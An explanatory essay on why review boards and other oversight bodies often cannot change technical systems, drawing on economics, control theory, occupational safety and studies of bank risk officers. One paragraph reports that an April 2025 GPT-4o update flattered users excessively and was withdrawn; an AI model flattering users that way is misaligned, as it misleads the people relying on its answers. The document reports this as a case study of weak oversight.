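# Why oversight bodies in large organisations often cannot change technical systems

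## What separates advising on a technical system from controlling it?

Most large organisations that build or run complicated technical systems have *oversight bodies*, which are people, offices or committees appointed to check technical decisions that others make. Examples include safety offices at space agencies, risk officers at banks, and review boards or ethics teams at many software companies. *Line management*, the chain of managers who answer for output, schedule and budget, usually makes the decisions being checked. Some oversight bodies have stopped dangerous work, while others saw the danger and objected, but the work went ahead. Researchers in economics, organisational sociology and safety engineering have spent decades studying why, and much of their explanation concerns how an objection leads, or fails to lead, to a change in the system.

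In an invented but ordinary case, a bank's payments team wants to release a new version of its software on Thursday night. On Tuesday a review board of six senior engineers opposes the release, because nobody has tested whether the team can go back to the old version if the new one fails. The board's secretary records the objection in the minutes and sends them to the head of payments. She reads them and asks her team how likely a failure is. They tell her it is unlikely, and she weighs that against the date she has promised customers and decides to go ahead. This is an *override*, a superior's decision to proceed despite an oversight body's objection. On Thursday an engineer starts the deployment tool, the program that copies new software on to the bank's servers. The tool checks that the automatic tests have passed and that someone on a list of approvers has approved the release. The head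 of payments is on that list, and by ten o'clock the new version is handling customers' money.

The board's objection went from the meeting to the minutes to one manager's inbox and no further, though nobody broke a rule or hid anything. If the manager had agreed with the board, the release would have waited and the board would have looked powerful, but the outcome would still have depended on her.

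### Formal, informal and real authority

A *decision right* is the recognised power to settle a given question, such as whether to launch. The head of payments holds one under the bank's rules, which makes it *formal authority*. Formal authority can also come from contracts, ownership or law. The review board has no decision right, but it may have *informal authority*, which is influence based on a promise, standing or expertise.

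Suppose the head of payments at a bank tells the board that she will never release over its objection. While she keeps that promise, the board can stop a release, and people in the bank may start to call this a veto. But the right to decide is still hers, and she can withdraw the promise in the very meeting where the board tries to use it (economists model this as revocable delegation). A board member can also earn influence that she never granted. If he has correctly predicted the last three outages, engineers will show him their plans before any meeting, and she will think twice before going against him. She cannot revoke that influence just by saying so, though she can stop listening to him or stop inviting him to meetings.

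*Real authority* is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the formal right to it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a small model of why the two come apart. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior studies them and learns their value with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. Her favourite project would bring her a gain of B. His favourite would bring her, on average, only αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, since a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected gain is therefore

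E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what the studying costs her. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, and they arise with probability (1 − E)·e. Put in some illustrative numbers: if the superior masters one proposal in ten and the team masters nine in ten, the team settles the matter 81 per cent of the time without any formal right at all. Overload and urgency both push in this direction. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors, and outside examiners of a thesis, usually have to rubber-stamp if they get involved only once the finished document arrives.

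An advisory board is in a weaker position than the superior in this model, who can always reverse the subordinate. But the model implies that giving the board a formal right to reverse decisions would not be enough to give it control, and data on real boards are consistent with that. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covered over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards, committees much like the one in the example, approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

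A high approval rate proves little by itself, since teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But 3.8 per cent of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. People from the industry attributed this to the complexity of major changes, which is plausible, but the boards were still approving some changes that caused incidents. The FCA suggested that many boards perform a "flight control" role, scheduling changes more than checking them. Workload may be part of the reason. The study's totals work out to roughly forty major changes per firm per week, and a committee that tried to understand all of them thoroughly would have little time for other work.

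### Where oversight bodies sit in a decision

"Decision" is itself too coarse a word here. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided it into four steps:

- *initiation*: someone draws up a proposal;
- *ratification*: someone chooses which proposals to carry out;
- *implementation*: someone carries them out;
- *monitoring*: someone measures how well the decision-makers did, and rewards them accordingly.

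Fama and Jensen distinguish decision management from decision control. Decision management means initiating and implementing decisions, which the same people usually do. Decision control means ratifying and monitoring them. They argue that where managers do not bear the financial consequences of their own decisions, organisations survive by giving decision control to somebody else. At the top of a company, the board of directors has this control, and can hire and fire senior managers, set their pay and ratify important decisions.

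In the bank, the payments team initiates and implements, and its head ratifies. The review board gives advice just before ratification but ratifies nothing. After the release it may collect incident reports, but it has no say in anyone's bonus or promotion, so it can measure performance but not reward it, which is only half of monitoring. Many oversight bodies have only these two roles, advising before ratification and measuring afterwards. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, a board of directors that could only write to the chief executive would not count as decision control. They also expect that managers who bring information to the directors can lose their jobs only with the directors' consent, which protects them from reprisals. A reviewer whose boss reports to the head of payments has no such protection.

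The theory explains only the checks that protect people with a claim on the profits, which limits how far it applies to safety. A customer whose rent payment fails on Friday morning has no such claim, and the theory gives no reason to expect that the bank will build an equally strong check to protect that customer.

### The control loop

Even a board that ratifies decisions settles only what people ought to do, and the technical system may still do something else. Engineers have a stricter idea of control that covers what the system does. In a *control loop*, a controller repeatedly observes a system, compares it with a goal and acts on it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety in the same way, arguing that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the limits on what a system may do. She takes from control theory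 four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a device, a person or an office.

To control a technical system, an oversight body must have a goal. For safety, this means a constraint specific enough for someone to notice when it is broken. "No release without a tested way to reverse it" is specific enough, but "Consider the risks of each release" is too vague because every release satisfies it. A board that lacks a specific constraint can often add one by rewriting its own terms of reference.

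A controller must also have a means of acting on the system, which engineers call an actuator. Valves, brakes and heater switches are examples. The bank's board has no actuator except the head of payments, who has other goals to meet. Of the conditions for control, this is the one an advisory body fails completely. Leveson describes organisations as stacks of control loops in which each level sets constraints for the level below, sometimes in detail and sometimes only as objectives. A board that could impose a binding constraint, and find out whether people kept it, would control the software without operating it directly.

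A controller also needs a model of the system: its present state and how it would respond to a change. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had full power over his ship but left the mooring wrongly believing that the bow doors were shut. Distance makes review boards prone to the same problem. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. The programme found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It found that heavy approval slowed teams down, so they saved up their changes and released them in larger, riskier batches. These are correlations, and firms may well adopt heavier review because their systems are fragile. The FCA found fewer incidents in firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for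 more than a year. The evidence therefore counts against using a committee of outsiders as the main way to catch errors, but not against governance as such.

The last condition is feedback that shows the controller what state the system is in. Leveson cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and got a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A tick beside "rollback tested" on a form can mislead a review board in the same way, since it shows only that someone filled in the form. Some changes produce no form at all. Outside suppliers did over 30 per cent of the development work in the FCA's sample, and most of the firms did not effectively track suppliers' changes.

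A control loop that meets all four conditions can still fail because of delay. In an emergency, the key measure is the *stop time*, the time from the first sign of trouble until the system has stopped. A board that meets on Tuesdays may learn of a fault six days late, while the average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes a year, or about 96 a day. Leveson notes that a common remedy is to delegate responsibility to a lower level that gets its information sooner. At the bank, the board might set the constraint and give the engineer on duty the right to shut the release down. The board would then have more control over the software, even though it would make fewer decisions itself.

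### Why built-in measures outrank rules

Occupational safety reached a similar view. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard. The best is to eliminate it, for instance by no longer using a toxic chemical. The second is to substitute something safer, and the third is to use engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls, which include training, job rotation and limits on access, rank fourth, and protective equipment such as gloves and hard hats ranks last. The top three work without much human interaction, while the bottom two need steady effort from workers and supervisors.

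Leveson gives the example of a high-power outlet behind a door. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power without anyone having to remember to do it. Using a sensor and a controller that sends a shut-off command instead adds several parts that can fail. If a sign replaces the circuit, safety depends on people reading it.

By this ranking, most of what a review board produces is administrative, such as a rule that rollback must be tested before release. That rule becomes a *technical control*, a limit built into the system, once the deployment tool blocks any release that lacks a successful rollback test. The head of payments could still bypass the requirement, but she would have to order an engineer to alter the tool, which is more conspicuous than leaving an email unanswered. According to NIOSH, one mark of a good engineering control is that users cannot modify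 or interfere with it.

The evidence for the ranking is fairly good for injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Training alone was ineffective. However, only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the search ended in 2015, and there was little evidence on administrative controls and audits. The case for built-in measures is therefore stronger than any conclusion about rules. Applying the result to software is an analogy, but it seems reasonable because the explanation, that a safeguard that depends on someone's decision will sometimes go unused, is not specific to factories.

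Advisers find it hardest to get the strongest measures adopted. In *Prevention Strategies in Industrial Hygiene*, Roelofs, Barbeau and colleagues (2003) cite an earlier study of 206 consultations in which specialists from an occupational health clinic advised businesses on hazards. The businesses carried out 64 per cent of the administrative recommendations, 50 per cent of the engineering ones and 25 per cent of those to substitute a safer material. The last figure rests on few cases, since the specialists proposed substitution only 8 per cent of the time, and doubts about how well the substitutes would perform may explain some of the reluctance. But Roelofs and colleagues also list the specialists' "lack of power to effect changes in production" among the barriers to such changes.

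Built-in limits enforce the designer's mistakes as well as the designer's intentions. In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an airliner whose software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. The software detected a landing from the weight on the wheels and how fast they spun. On a very wet runway the wheels slid, so the software did not register the landing and the pilots could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Somebody has to be able to correct a technical control, and whoever can do so has a good deal of power over the system.

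### A ladder of power

The power of an oversight body over a release can therefore take at least five forms, from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What the oversight body has | What follows when it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | It receives plans or reports, perhaps after the event | Nothing, unless someone chooses to ask its opinion |
| Being consulted | It gives an opinion before the decision | The decision-maker weighs the opinion and may proceed |
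| Having to sign | The procedure calls for its signature | The release waits while managers persuade it or find a superior to sign instead |
| Being able to block | Its refusal is final under the rules | The release is forbidden, and going ahead means breaking a rule |
| Holding the switch | It controls the access or mechanism that starts and stops the system | The software does not run |

The bank's board stands on the second rung. An independent technical authority, an engineering office outside the programme that owns the technical requirements and alone may waive them, stands on the fourth. Moving from the fourth rung to the fifth gives a body the means to enforce a right it already has. Even a body on a high rung needs other things to control a system, such as knowledge of what the software is doing, without which a board that can stop releases will stop the wrong ones.

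OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, is an example of the second rung. The company's measurements and trials with users looked good, but some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers had no veto, and OpenAI launched the update. It then found that the model flattered users excessively, and withdrew the update. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call", but the testers had only an impression to offer, and the release process included no test for flattery that could have backed them up.

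According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company then announced that behavioural problems would block future launches. This rule lifts testers to the fourth rung only if someone outside the launch team decides what counts as a problem, and only if the managers who adopted the rule cannot suspend it for a launch they care about. The bank's board has a similar weakness, because it can block releases only as long as the head of payments keeps the promise she made last spring. If she stops, the board will go back to being consulted, without any change to the bank's rules.

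## Why can a promised veto be withdrawn when it matters most?

No court would enforce the head of payments' promise to her review board. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract, which people keep only because they expect to lose something if the relationship sours. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) worked out when a boss will keep such a promise in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They start from the claim that decision rights inside a firm are "loaned, not owned", so a delegated veto lasts only while the boss gains more by honouring it than by ignoring it.

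### The price of keeping a promise

In the original model, a subordinate searches for business projects and a boss decides which ones to carry out. The model also fits a veto if the "project" is a reviewer's recommendation to stop a release, though Baker and colleagues do not apply it this way.

In each period, say a month, the reviewer looks for a reason to stop a release and recommends a stop if he finds one. The boss sees whether the stop would help or hurt her, and accepts or rejects it. If he finds nothing, or she rejects the stop, both get zero. The symbols are:

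- a: the probability that the reviewer finds a reason to stop, which rises with his effort;
- c(a): what that effort costs him;
- X_H: his benefit if the boss accepts the stop;
- p: the probability that the stop also benefits the boss, for instance by sparing her a costly failure;
- Y_H: her gain from a stop of that kind;
- Y_L: her payoff from an unwelcome stop, a negative number;
- r: the rate at which she discounts the future from one period to the next.

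Suppose first that she has promised nothing. She accepts only the stops that benefit her. The reviewer knows this and chooses the a that maximises a·p·X_H − c(a). The joint value of the arrangement per period, with C for centralised, is

V^C = a·p·(X_H + Y_H) − c(a)

If she promises to accept every stop, and he believes her, he maximises a·X_H − c(a) instead. He works harder because none of his findings go to waste. With this higher a, the joint value under delegation is

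V^D = a·[X_H + p·Y_H + (1 − p)·Y_L] − c(a)

Now the reviewer recommends an unwelcome stop. If the boss honours her promise, she bears Y_L today and the arrangement goes on producing V^D in every later period. If she overrides him, she loses nothing today, but he never trusts her again and they fall back to V^C. One unit per period, starting next period and continuing for ever, is worth 1/r today. She therefore keeps her word if

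Y_L + V^D/r > V^C/r

or, after multiplying by r and rearranging,

V^D − V^C > −rY_L

The left side is the gain from delegation, and the right side is the temptation to renege. The boss's decision depends on the joint values, not just her own share, because a reviewer who likes having his findings acted on will accept a lower salary. She can therefore in principle collect the whole gain, and she loses it when he stops believing her.

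Let X_H = Y_H = 1, p = 0.6, c(a) = a² and r = 0.3. Without a promise, the reviewer maximises 0.6a − a², which gives a = 0.3 and V^C = 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.09 = 0.27. With a promise, he maximises a − a², so a rises to 0.5. The outcome then depends on how much an unwelcome stop harms the boss.

| | Unwelcome stop costs 0.5 | Unwelcome stop costs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| V^D | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| V^C | 0.27 | 0.27 |
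| Gain from delegation | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Temptation to renege | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| The promise | holds | breaks |

In the right-hand column, delegation is still worth having, but the boss would not stick to it. With these numbers, her promise is credible up to a cost of 0.56, while delegation creates value up to a cost of 1.40. Between those two costs, a veto would be worth having if the reviewer could believe that the boss would honour it.

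Each column of the table has one size of unwelcome stop, so a reviewer in the right-hand column would know from the start that the promise was empty. Real stops vary in size. Suppose the boss loses 0.5 from nearly every unwelcome stop, so that delegation brings in about 0.18 per period and the future of the arrangement is worth 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. She can sincerely honour the veto for years and then override the first stop that would lose her more than 0.6. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), looking back on the model in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, define a subordinate's power by the worst proposal that the boss has credibly promised to accept. By that measure, a long record of accepted small stops is little evidence of what will happen at a flagship launch.

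A boss withdraws a promised veto when she would lose a lot by stopping and does not share the reviewer's fear. If she sees the danger herself, she welcomes the stop and nobody needs a veto, so the promise does not necessarily fail whenever the danger is greatest.

Impatience makes this worse. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year, or whose company may run out of money, has little reason to care about the later benefits of trust. At r = 0.4, the temptation in the left-hand column rises to 0.20, and the manager breaks that promise too.

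A decent substitute for the reviewer can have the same effect. Gibbons and colleagues were surprised to find, in earlier work on bonuses, that even a mediocre formal contract can rule out a better informal one, because it leaves the parties better off after a broken promise. Suppose a checklist and some automatic tests raised V^C from 0.27 to 0.35 while leaving V^D at 0.45. The gain from delegation would shrink to 0.10, too little to sustain even the promise in the left-hand column.

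For safety reviewers, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the boss can pay the reviewer less when she delegates. In the left-hand column, delegating raises her own payoff from stops only from 0.18 to 0.20. The other 0.16 is the reviewer's gain, which she collects only by paying him less. If pay scales are fixed, she compares a gain of 0.02 with a temptation of 0.15, and overrides him. She might still benefit in other ways, perhaps because good engineers are keener to join a board that people listen to, but the model's condition is probably too optimistic for most companies.

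### Who knows what

Baker and colleagues also study a boss who cannot tell welcome stops from unwelcome ones before she decides, and so judges by the average. If an unwelcome stop loses her 0.9, the average stop is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.24 to her. She accepts every stop without having promised to, the reviewer searches with effort a = 0.5, and the joint value is 0.37. If she can tell the stops apart, she accepts only the welcome ones. The reviewer expects this and cuts his effort to 0.3, and the joint value falls to 0.27. Pay determines how that fall is divided, and if they share it, both end up worse off. A report that tells her the exact cost of each delay before she rules on it could therefore weaken a veto. Better information helps once unwelcome stops are harmful enough, which in this example means that each loses her more than 1.40.

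Aghion and Tirole find a related advantage in a superior's ignorance, though their model of real authority includes no broken promises. The subordinate's return on extra effort is (1 − E)·b, where E is, as before, the superior's chance of being informed and b is his benefit from getting his way. If she goes from being informed on one matter in ten to five in ten, his return falls from 0.9b to 0.5b and he studies less. They conclude that the best-run organisation in their model always overloads its superiors somewhat, because subordinates take more initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere. A superior with spare time could not get the same effect by promising to spend it playing golf, because she could break the promise.

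This may not help a reviewer if the boss is also hearing from the engineers who built the system. If he brings her a suspicion and they bring detailed measurements, she will tend to side with the engineers.

A formal veto would not fully solve this problem, because the reviewer would still depend on what the engineers told him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gets a benefit b from his own favourite option, but only a fraction β of that from the option an informed superior picks. Suppose the subordinate can make the superior's investigation easier by sharing what he knows. Each time this helps her understand a matter she would otherwise have missed, he receives β·b but gives up e·b, where e is the probability that he would have been informed and got his way. He therefore shares only if β is greater than e.

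On this reasoning, engineers who understand nine matters in ten will volunteer information to a reviewer with a veto only if the outcome he prefers is worth more than 90 per cent as much to them as the outcome they prefer. A launch team facing a delay is unlikely to value the reviewer's preferred outcome that highly. The basic model also implies that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule always gains from keeping his superior informed, so engineers may tell a reviewer who can only advise things that they would keep from one with a veto. When the two sides want nearly the same thing, formal authority can instead encourage people to share information. A company that gives reviewers a veto would still be wise to give them direct access to test results.

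### Can anyone inside a firm own a veto?

Baker and colleagues hold that only the top of a firm has formal authority. In their view, transferring it to a subordinate means divesting his unit, which becomes a separate company that he owns. This view rests on an argument by the economist Oliver Williamson, as reported by Foss (2001) in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*. A manager may promise to interfere only for good reasons, but no court will enforce the promise, so nobody can fully rely on it.

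Transferring ownership moves the temptation to renege to the new owner. Gibbons and colleagues note that after a spin-off, the former subordinate may renege by going ahead with projects that benefit him and harm his old boss. Similarly, an independent certifier with the final say over a veto might insist on a stop that benefits it slightly but costs its client a great deal of money.

Aghion and Tirole are less strict. They allow for an employee with an irrevocable right to make a particular decision, and list contracts, company charters, custom and law as possible sources of that right. American rules on clinical research provide a clear example in law. Under eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, officials of a hospital or university may reject a study that its institutional review board has approved, but may not approve one without the board's approval. The board's veto comes from the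 law, so it does not depend on a promise or on the board owning anything.

The claim that only ownership can secure a veto is therefore too strong, but it is roughly true of most internal review boards. No statute protects the bank's review board, and the managers who wrote its terms of reference can rewrite them. Some AI companies have tried to give certain decisions stronger protection through trusts and board committees.

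### Promises in practice

At Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, managers kept taking back authority that staff thought was theirs. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished most of the hierarchy. Anyone could propose a project, and people chose which projects to join. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved the proposals. Its official role after that was little more than to facilitate, but Foss writes that it frequently halted approved projects or changed who worked on them. Frustration peaked in 1995 at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", and from 1996 the company brought back layers of management. The unit that took over supervising projects had more formal power than the project leaders, but took great care not to disturb work already approved.

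Foss thinks the interference was the most likely reason for the retreat. He relies mostly on other people's published accounts, plus interviews with Kolind and a personnel manager. He also describes a competing explanation, that people joined more projects than they had time for and nobody kept track. The committee does not seem to have ever intended to stay out, so this is an imperfect example of a broken promise. Oticon's staff also held a revocable right to continue work, whereas a veto is a right to stop it. But their loss of motivation fits Baker and colleagues' model, which predicts this effect when people learn that their decisions may be overruled.

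Toyota has kept a promise that looks far more expensive. Its assembly workers can pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the production line. Helper and Henderson (2016) say that stopping a line that makes a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and argue that workers pull the cord only if they trust the company to keep its side of the bargain. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) repeats a BBC report from 2008 that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn.

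After a pull, though, a team leader comes over first, and the line stops only if the problem is still unsolved when the vehicle reaches a fixed position. The typical pull therefore costs much less than the per-minute figure suggests, and managers have thousands of chances a year to show that they will keep their promise. The model predicts that a promise will hold under these conditions. A comparison of two plants is weak evidence, however, and the counts include requests for help that did not stop the line.

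General Motors found it hard to build the same trust. In 1984 it proposed teams and joint problem-solving to its workers, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Helper and Henderson observe that such behaviour makes later promises harder to believe. They add that staff often cannot tell whether a boss who takes a hard line is exploiting them or has been forced into it by circumstances. A boss who overrides a veto can nearly always say that the launch was exceptional, and some of her staff will believe her.

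If they do not, her reputation gives her a reason to keep her word. Suppose three review boards hold similar promises and would all stop trusting her if she broke one. In the case where an unwelcome stop costs 0.9, breaking a promise would forfeit 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 per period. That exceeds the temptation of 0.27, so she would keep it. In *More on Selective Intervention*, a later post on the blog Judgment Calls, Foss lists reputation among the things that may hold top managers back, along with unions and the distance that a steep hierarchy puts between them and the details. But the reputation she builds may not protect a veto. Aghion and Tirole describe a patient superior who becomes known for overruling people only in matters important to her. Subordinates can accept that and still work hard, but it leaves a reviewer powerless over the launches the superior cares about most.

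Public commitments and laws can add a penalty that does not depend on what the staff think, such as lost customers or a fine. With a single board, a boss who would lose 0.9 by accepting a stop would forfeit future benefits worth 0.10/0.3, or about 0.33, by overriding it. The penalty would have to exceed the difference, about 0.57, to make her keep her word. It would also have to be likely, and outsiders cannot punish an override they never hear about.

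Rare disasters also weaken promises by hiding the benefit of stops. In the model, the boss knows how often stops benefit her, but in practice a delay shows up in this quarter's figures while a prevented disaster leaves nothing to see. If ignoring a sound objection leads to disaster one time in a thousand, a boss who ignores fifty of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, and may reasonably start to think that her reviewers worry too much. With a loss of 0.5 from an unwelcome stop, the gain from delegation falls from 0.18 to 0.12 if her estimate of p drifts from 0.6 to 0.2. The temptation is still 0.15, which now exceeds the gain, so she breaks a promise that she used to keep, even if all fifty objections were sound.

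## Why do organisations create oversight that leaves the work unchanged?

In the model of a promised veto, a boss values her reviewer only for the bad releases he stops, but a real bank has other reasons to keep a review board. An insurer, a regulator or a retailer choosing a payments provider may ask whether senior engineers review every release. The bank benefits from being able to answer yes, even if the board has never stopped a release. If the bank gains more from that answer than from the releases the board stops, managers have a good reason to keep the board but little reason to strengthen it.

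In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that much formal structure reflects shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, such as the belief that a serious company has a personnel department. They call these beliefs myths. A myth in this sense may be true, but people accept it without checking whether the structure helps a particular organisation. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains *legitimacy*, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and competent. Legitimacy brings resources and stability, and makes the organisation more likely to survive.

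These structures often get in the way of the work. A general rule may fit a particular job badly, and different outsiders may make conflicting demands. Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation often keeps the official structure but lets a lasting gap open between it and daily work, which is called *decoupling*. Dropping the structure would lose the organisation support, and enforcing it would disrupt production. Managers help to maintain the gap by inspecting little, keeping goals vague and trusting professionals to do their jobs, since close inspection would expose it.

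Suppose the bank's review board requires every release to have a tested way to return to the old version. The payments team ticks the box on the form and usually skips the test. Auditors see complete forms, the team meets its dates, and the board's members believe they have made releases safer. Nobody has to override the board, because its rule doesn't change how the team works.

Organisations sometimes create such oversight cynically, but it can also arise without intent. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. In firms under identical pressures, practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units without coordinating them, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. At the bank, an unplanned gap could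 arise if one team takes "tested" to mean a full rehearsal and another takes it to mean that somebody has read the instructions.

### Rules that people follow to no effect

Suppose the bank now sends inspectors, and the payments team tests that it can reverse each release before it goes live. The team runs the test on a copy of the database with a thousand accounts, where reversing the release takes a minute. On the live database, which has ten million accounts, it would take all weekend. The bank is therefore hardly safer than before, even though everyone has complied.

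Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the gap between a practice and its intended result deserves more attention. Outsiders increasingly demand accountability and transparency, which pushes organisations to do what their policies require, but the required practice may still do little for its stated purpose. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, distinguish this "means–ends" decoupling from "policy–practice" decoupling, in which organisations don't do what their policies require.

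The distinction matters because inspection, which narrows a gap between policy and practice, can worsen means–ends decoupling. Inspectors need concrete, uniform rules that they can check, and such rules leave engineers less room to choose the test that a particular release needs. Means–ends decoupling lasts longest where people cannot easily tell what works, as when they are trying to prevent rare disasters. A bank that has a serious outage every ten years, for example, will wait a long time to learn whether its rollback rule helps.

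The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and over time courts came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance. If the structures leave hiring and promotion as they were, this is *symbolic compliance*, though some compliance staff do win real cooperation. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations mostly conform to beliefs that already exist around them, whereas the employers Edelman studied helped to shape the standard by which courts then judged them. An outside judge may therefore be unable to see the gap between an organisation's compliance structures and its actual practice.

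Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors cannot redo all the work, so they check the system of controls over it, and organisations respond by producing what auditors can check. At the bank, an auditor would check whether the review board met and kept minutes. The board can then keep better minutes without getting better at finding faults. If Power is right, more auditors may only produce more paperwork.

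*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) focuses more on people inside the organisation. In the paper, "safety work" is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, risk assessments and meetings. The "safety of work" is whether the people doing the dangerous job come to harm. Safety work can reassure managers and safety staff as well as outsiders, so it can continue without any evidence that it prevents accidents. That makes it hard to remove even when no regulator asks for it.

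A weakness of all these accounts is that they can explain almost any ineffective review board after the event. Evidence that creating an oversight body reliably makes organisations safer would count against them, but testing this requires data on both the body and the outcome. Banks have some of the best data, because they disclose who manages their risks, and stock markets and regulatory filings show some of the risks they take.

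### Chief risk officers and new derivatives

After a series of scandals around 2000, new American laws and regulations pressed banks to manage risk better, and many appointed a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied what happened to the banks' holdings of *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or a currency.

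They examined the holdings of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to make heavy use of the riskiest derivatives: credit derivatives, and options and swaps that the parties trade directly with each other. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. At JP Morgan, for example, the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. This growth is weak evidence of the appointment's effect, because credit derivatives were spreading through the whole industry at the time.

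Their first explanation is that the experts had their own agenda. Banks had less use for warnings of disaster in the calm 1990s, so risk managers began to present themselves as able to raise *risk-adjusted returns*, or profit relative to the risk taken. Suppose a position earns $12 million a year and the bank's model requires a cushion of $100 million against losses, so the return on the cushion is 12 per cent. If the bank pays $2 million a year for a credit derivative that covers most of the possible loss, the required cushion falls to $40 million and the return rises to 25 per cent. The bank can then use the other $60 million to support one and a half more such positions.

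If the bank judges its risk officer by this ratio, the officer has done well. But if the seller of the protection cannot pay, the bank has two and a half times the original exposure and the same cushion. In a Newswise release on the study, Pernell says that risk officers saw derivatives as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits". On this account, the banks created an office to reduce risk but filled it with people who were trying to optimise risk. Those officers had real influence and used it, so they are a poor example of powerless oversight.

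An earlier paper by Dobbin, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), contrasts this with the usual sociological account, in which compliance experts exaggerate what the law requires. The experts in this case did not need to exaggerate, because they could sell the same strategies as a way both to comply and to make money.

The second explanation is "organisational licensing". Trading managers saw that somebody else now looked after risk, and policed themselves less. An extra check can then do harm. Suppose the managers stop 60 per cent of bad trades themselves, so 40 per cent get through. A new risk officer who catches 30 per cent of the remainder cuts that to 28 per cent. But if his arrival leads the managers to stop only 30 per cent, 49 per cent get through even after his checks, which is more than before he arrived.

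Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* independently supports the first explanation. It draws on a survey and interviews of risk staff at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis. Eight of the chief risk officers were deeply involved in strategy. Four of these had built risk-adjusted measures into how the bank judged its businesses, while the other four relied more on experience and used their knowledge of past failures to challenge plans. The agenda that Pernell and colleagues describe therefore existed, but it was not universal. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell herself raised the puzzle of why many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis yet got into much less trouble with derivatives.

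Mikes also found signs of oversight designed to satisfy outsiders. A quarter of the risk officers who responded thought regulatory compliance was the main reason to quantify operational risk, the risk of loss from things like failed systems and human error. Some complained that large compliance projects created a bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk.

### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

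Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more encouraging result by measuring the strength of banks' risk functions. They followed 72 American banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2007. One hypothesis they set out to test, close to Meyer and Rowan's, was that banks hire risk staff only to please their supervisors and give those staff no "real powers".

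Their index combines six facts about each bank in each year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's.

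An organisation can create an office without giving it much standing. Over the whole period, banks had a chief risk officer in 81 per cent of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 21 per cent. In 69 per cent, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

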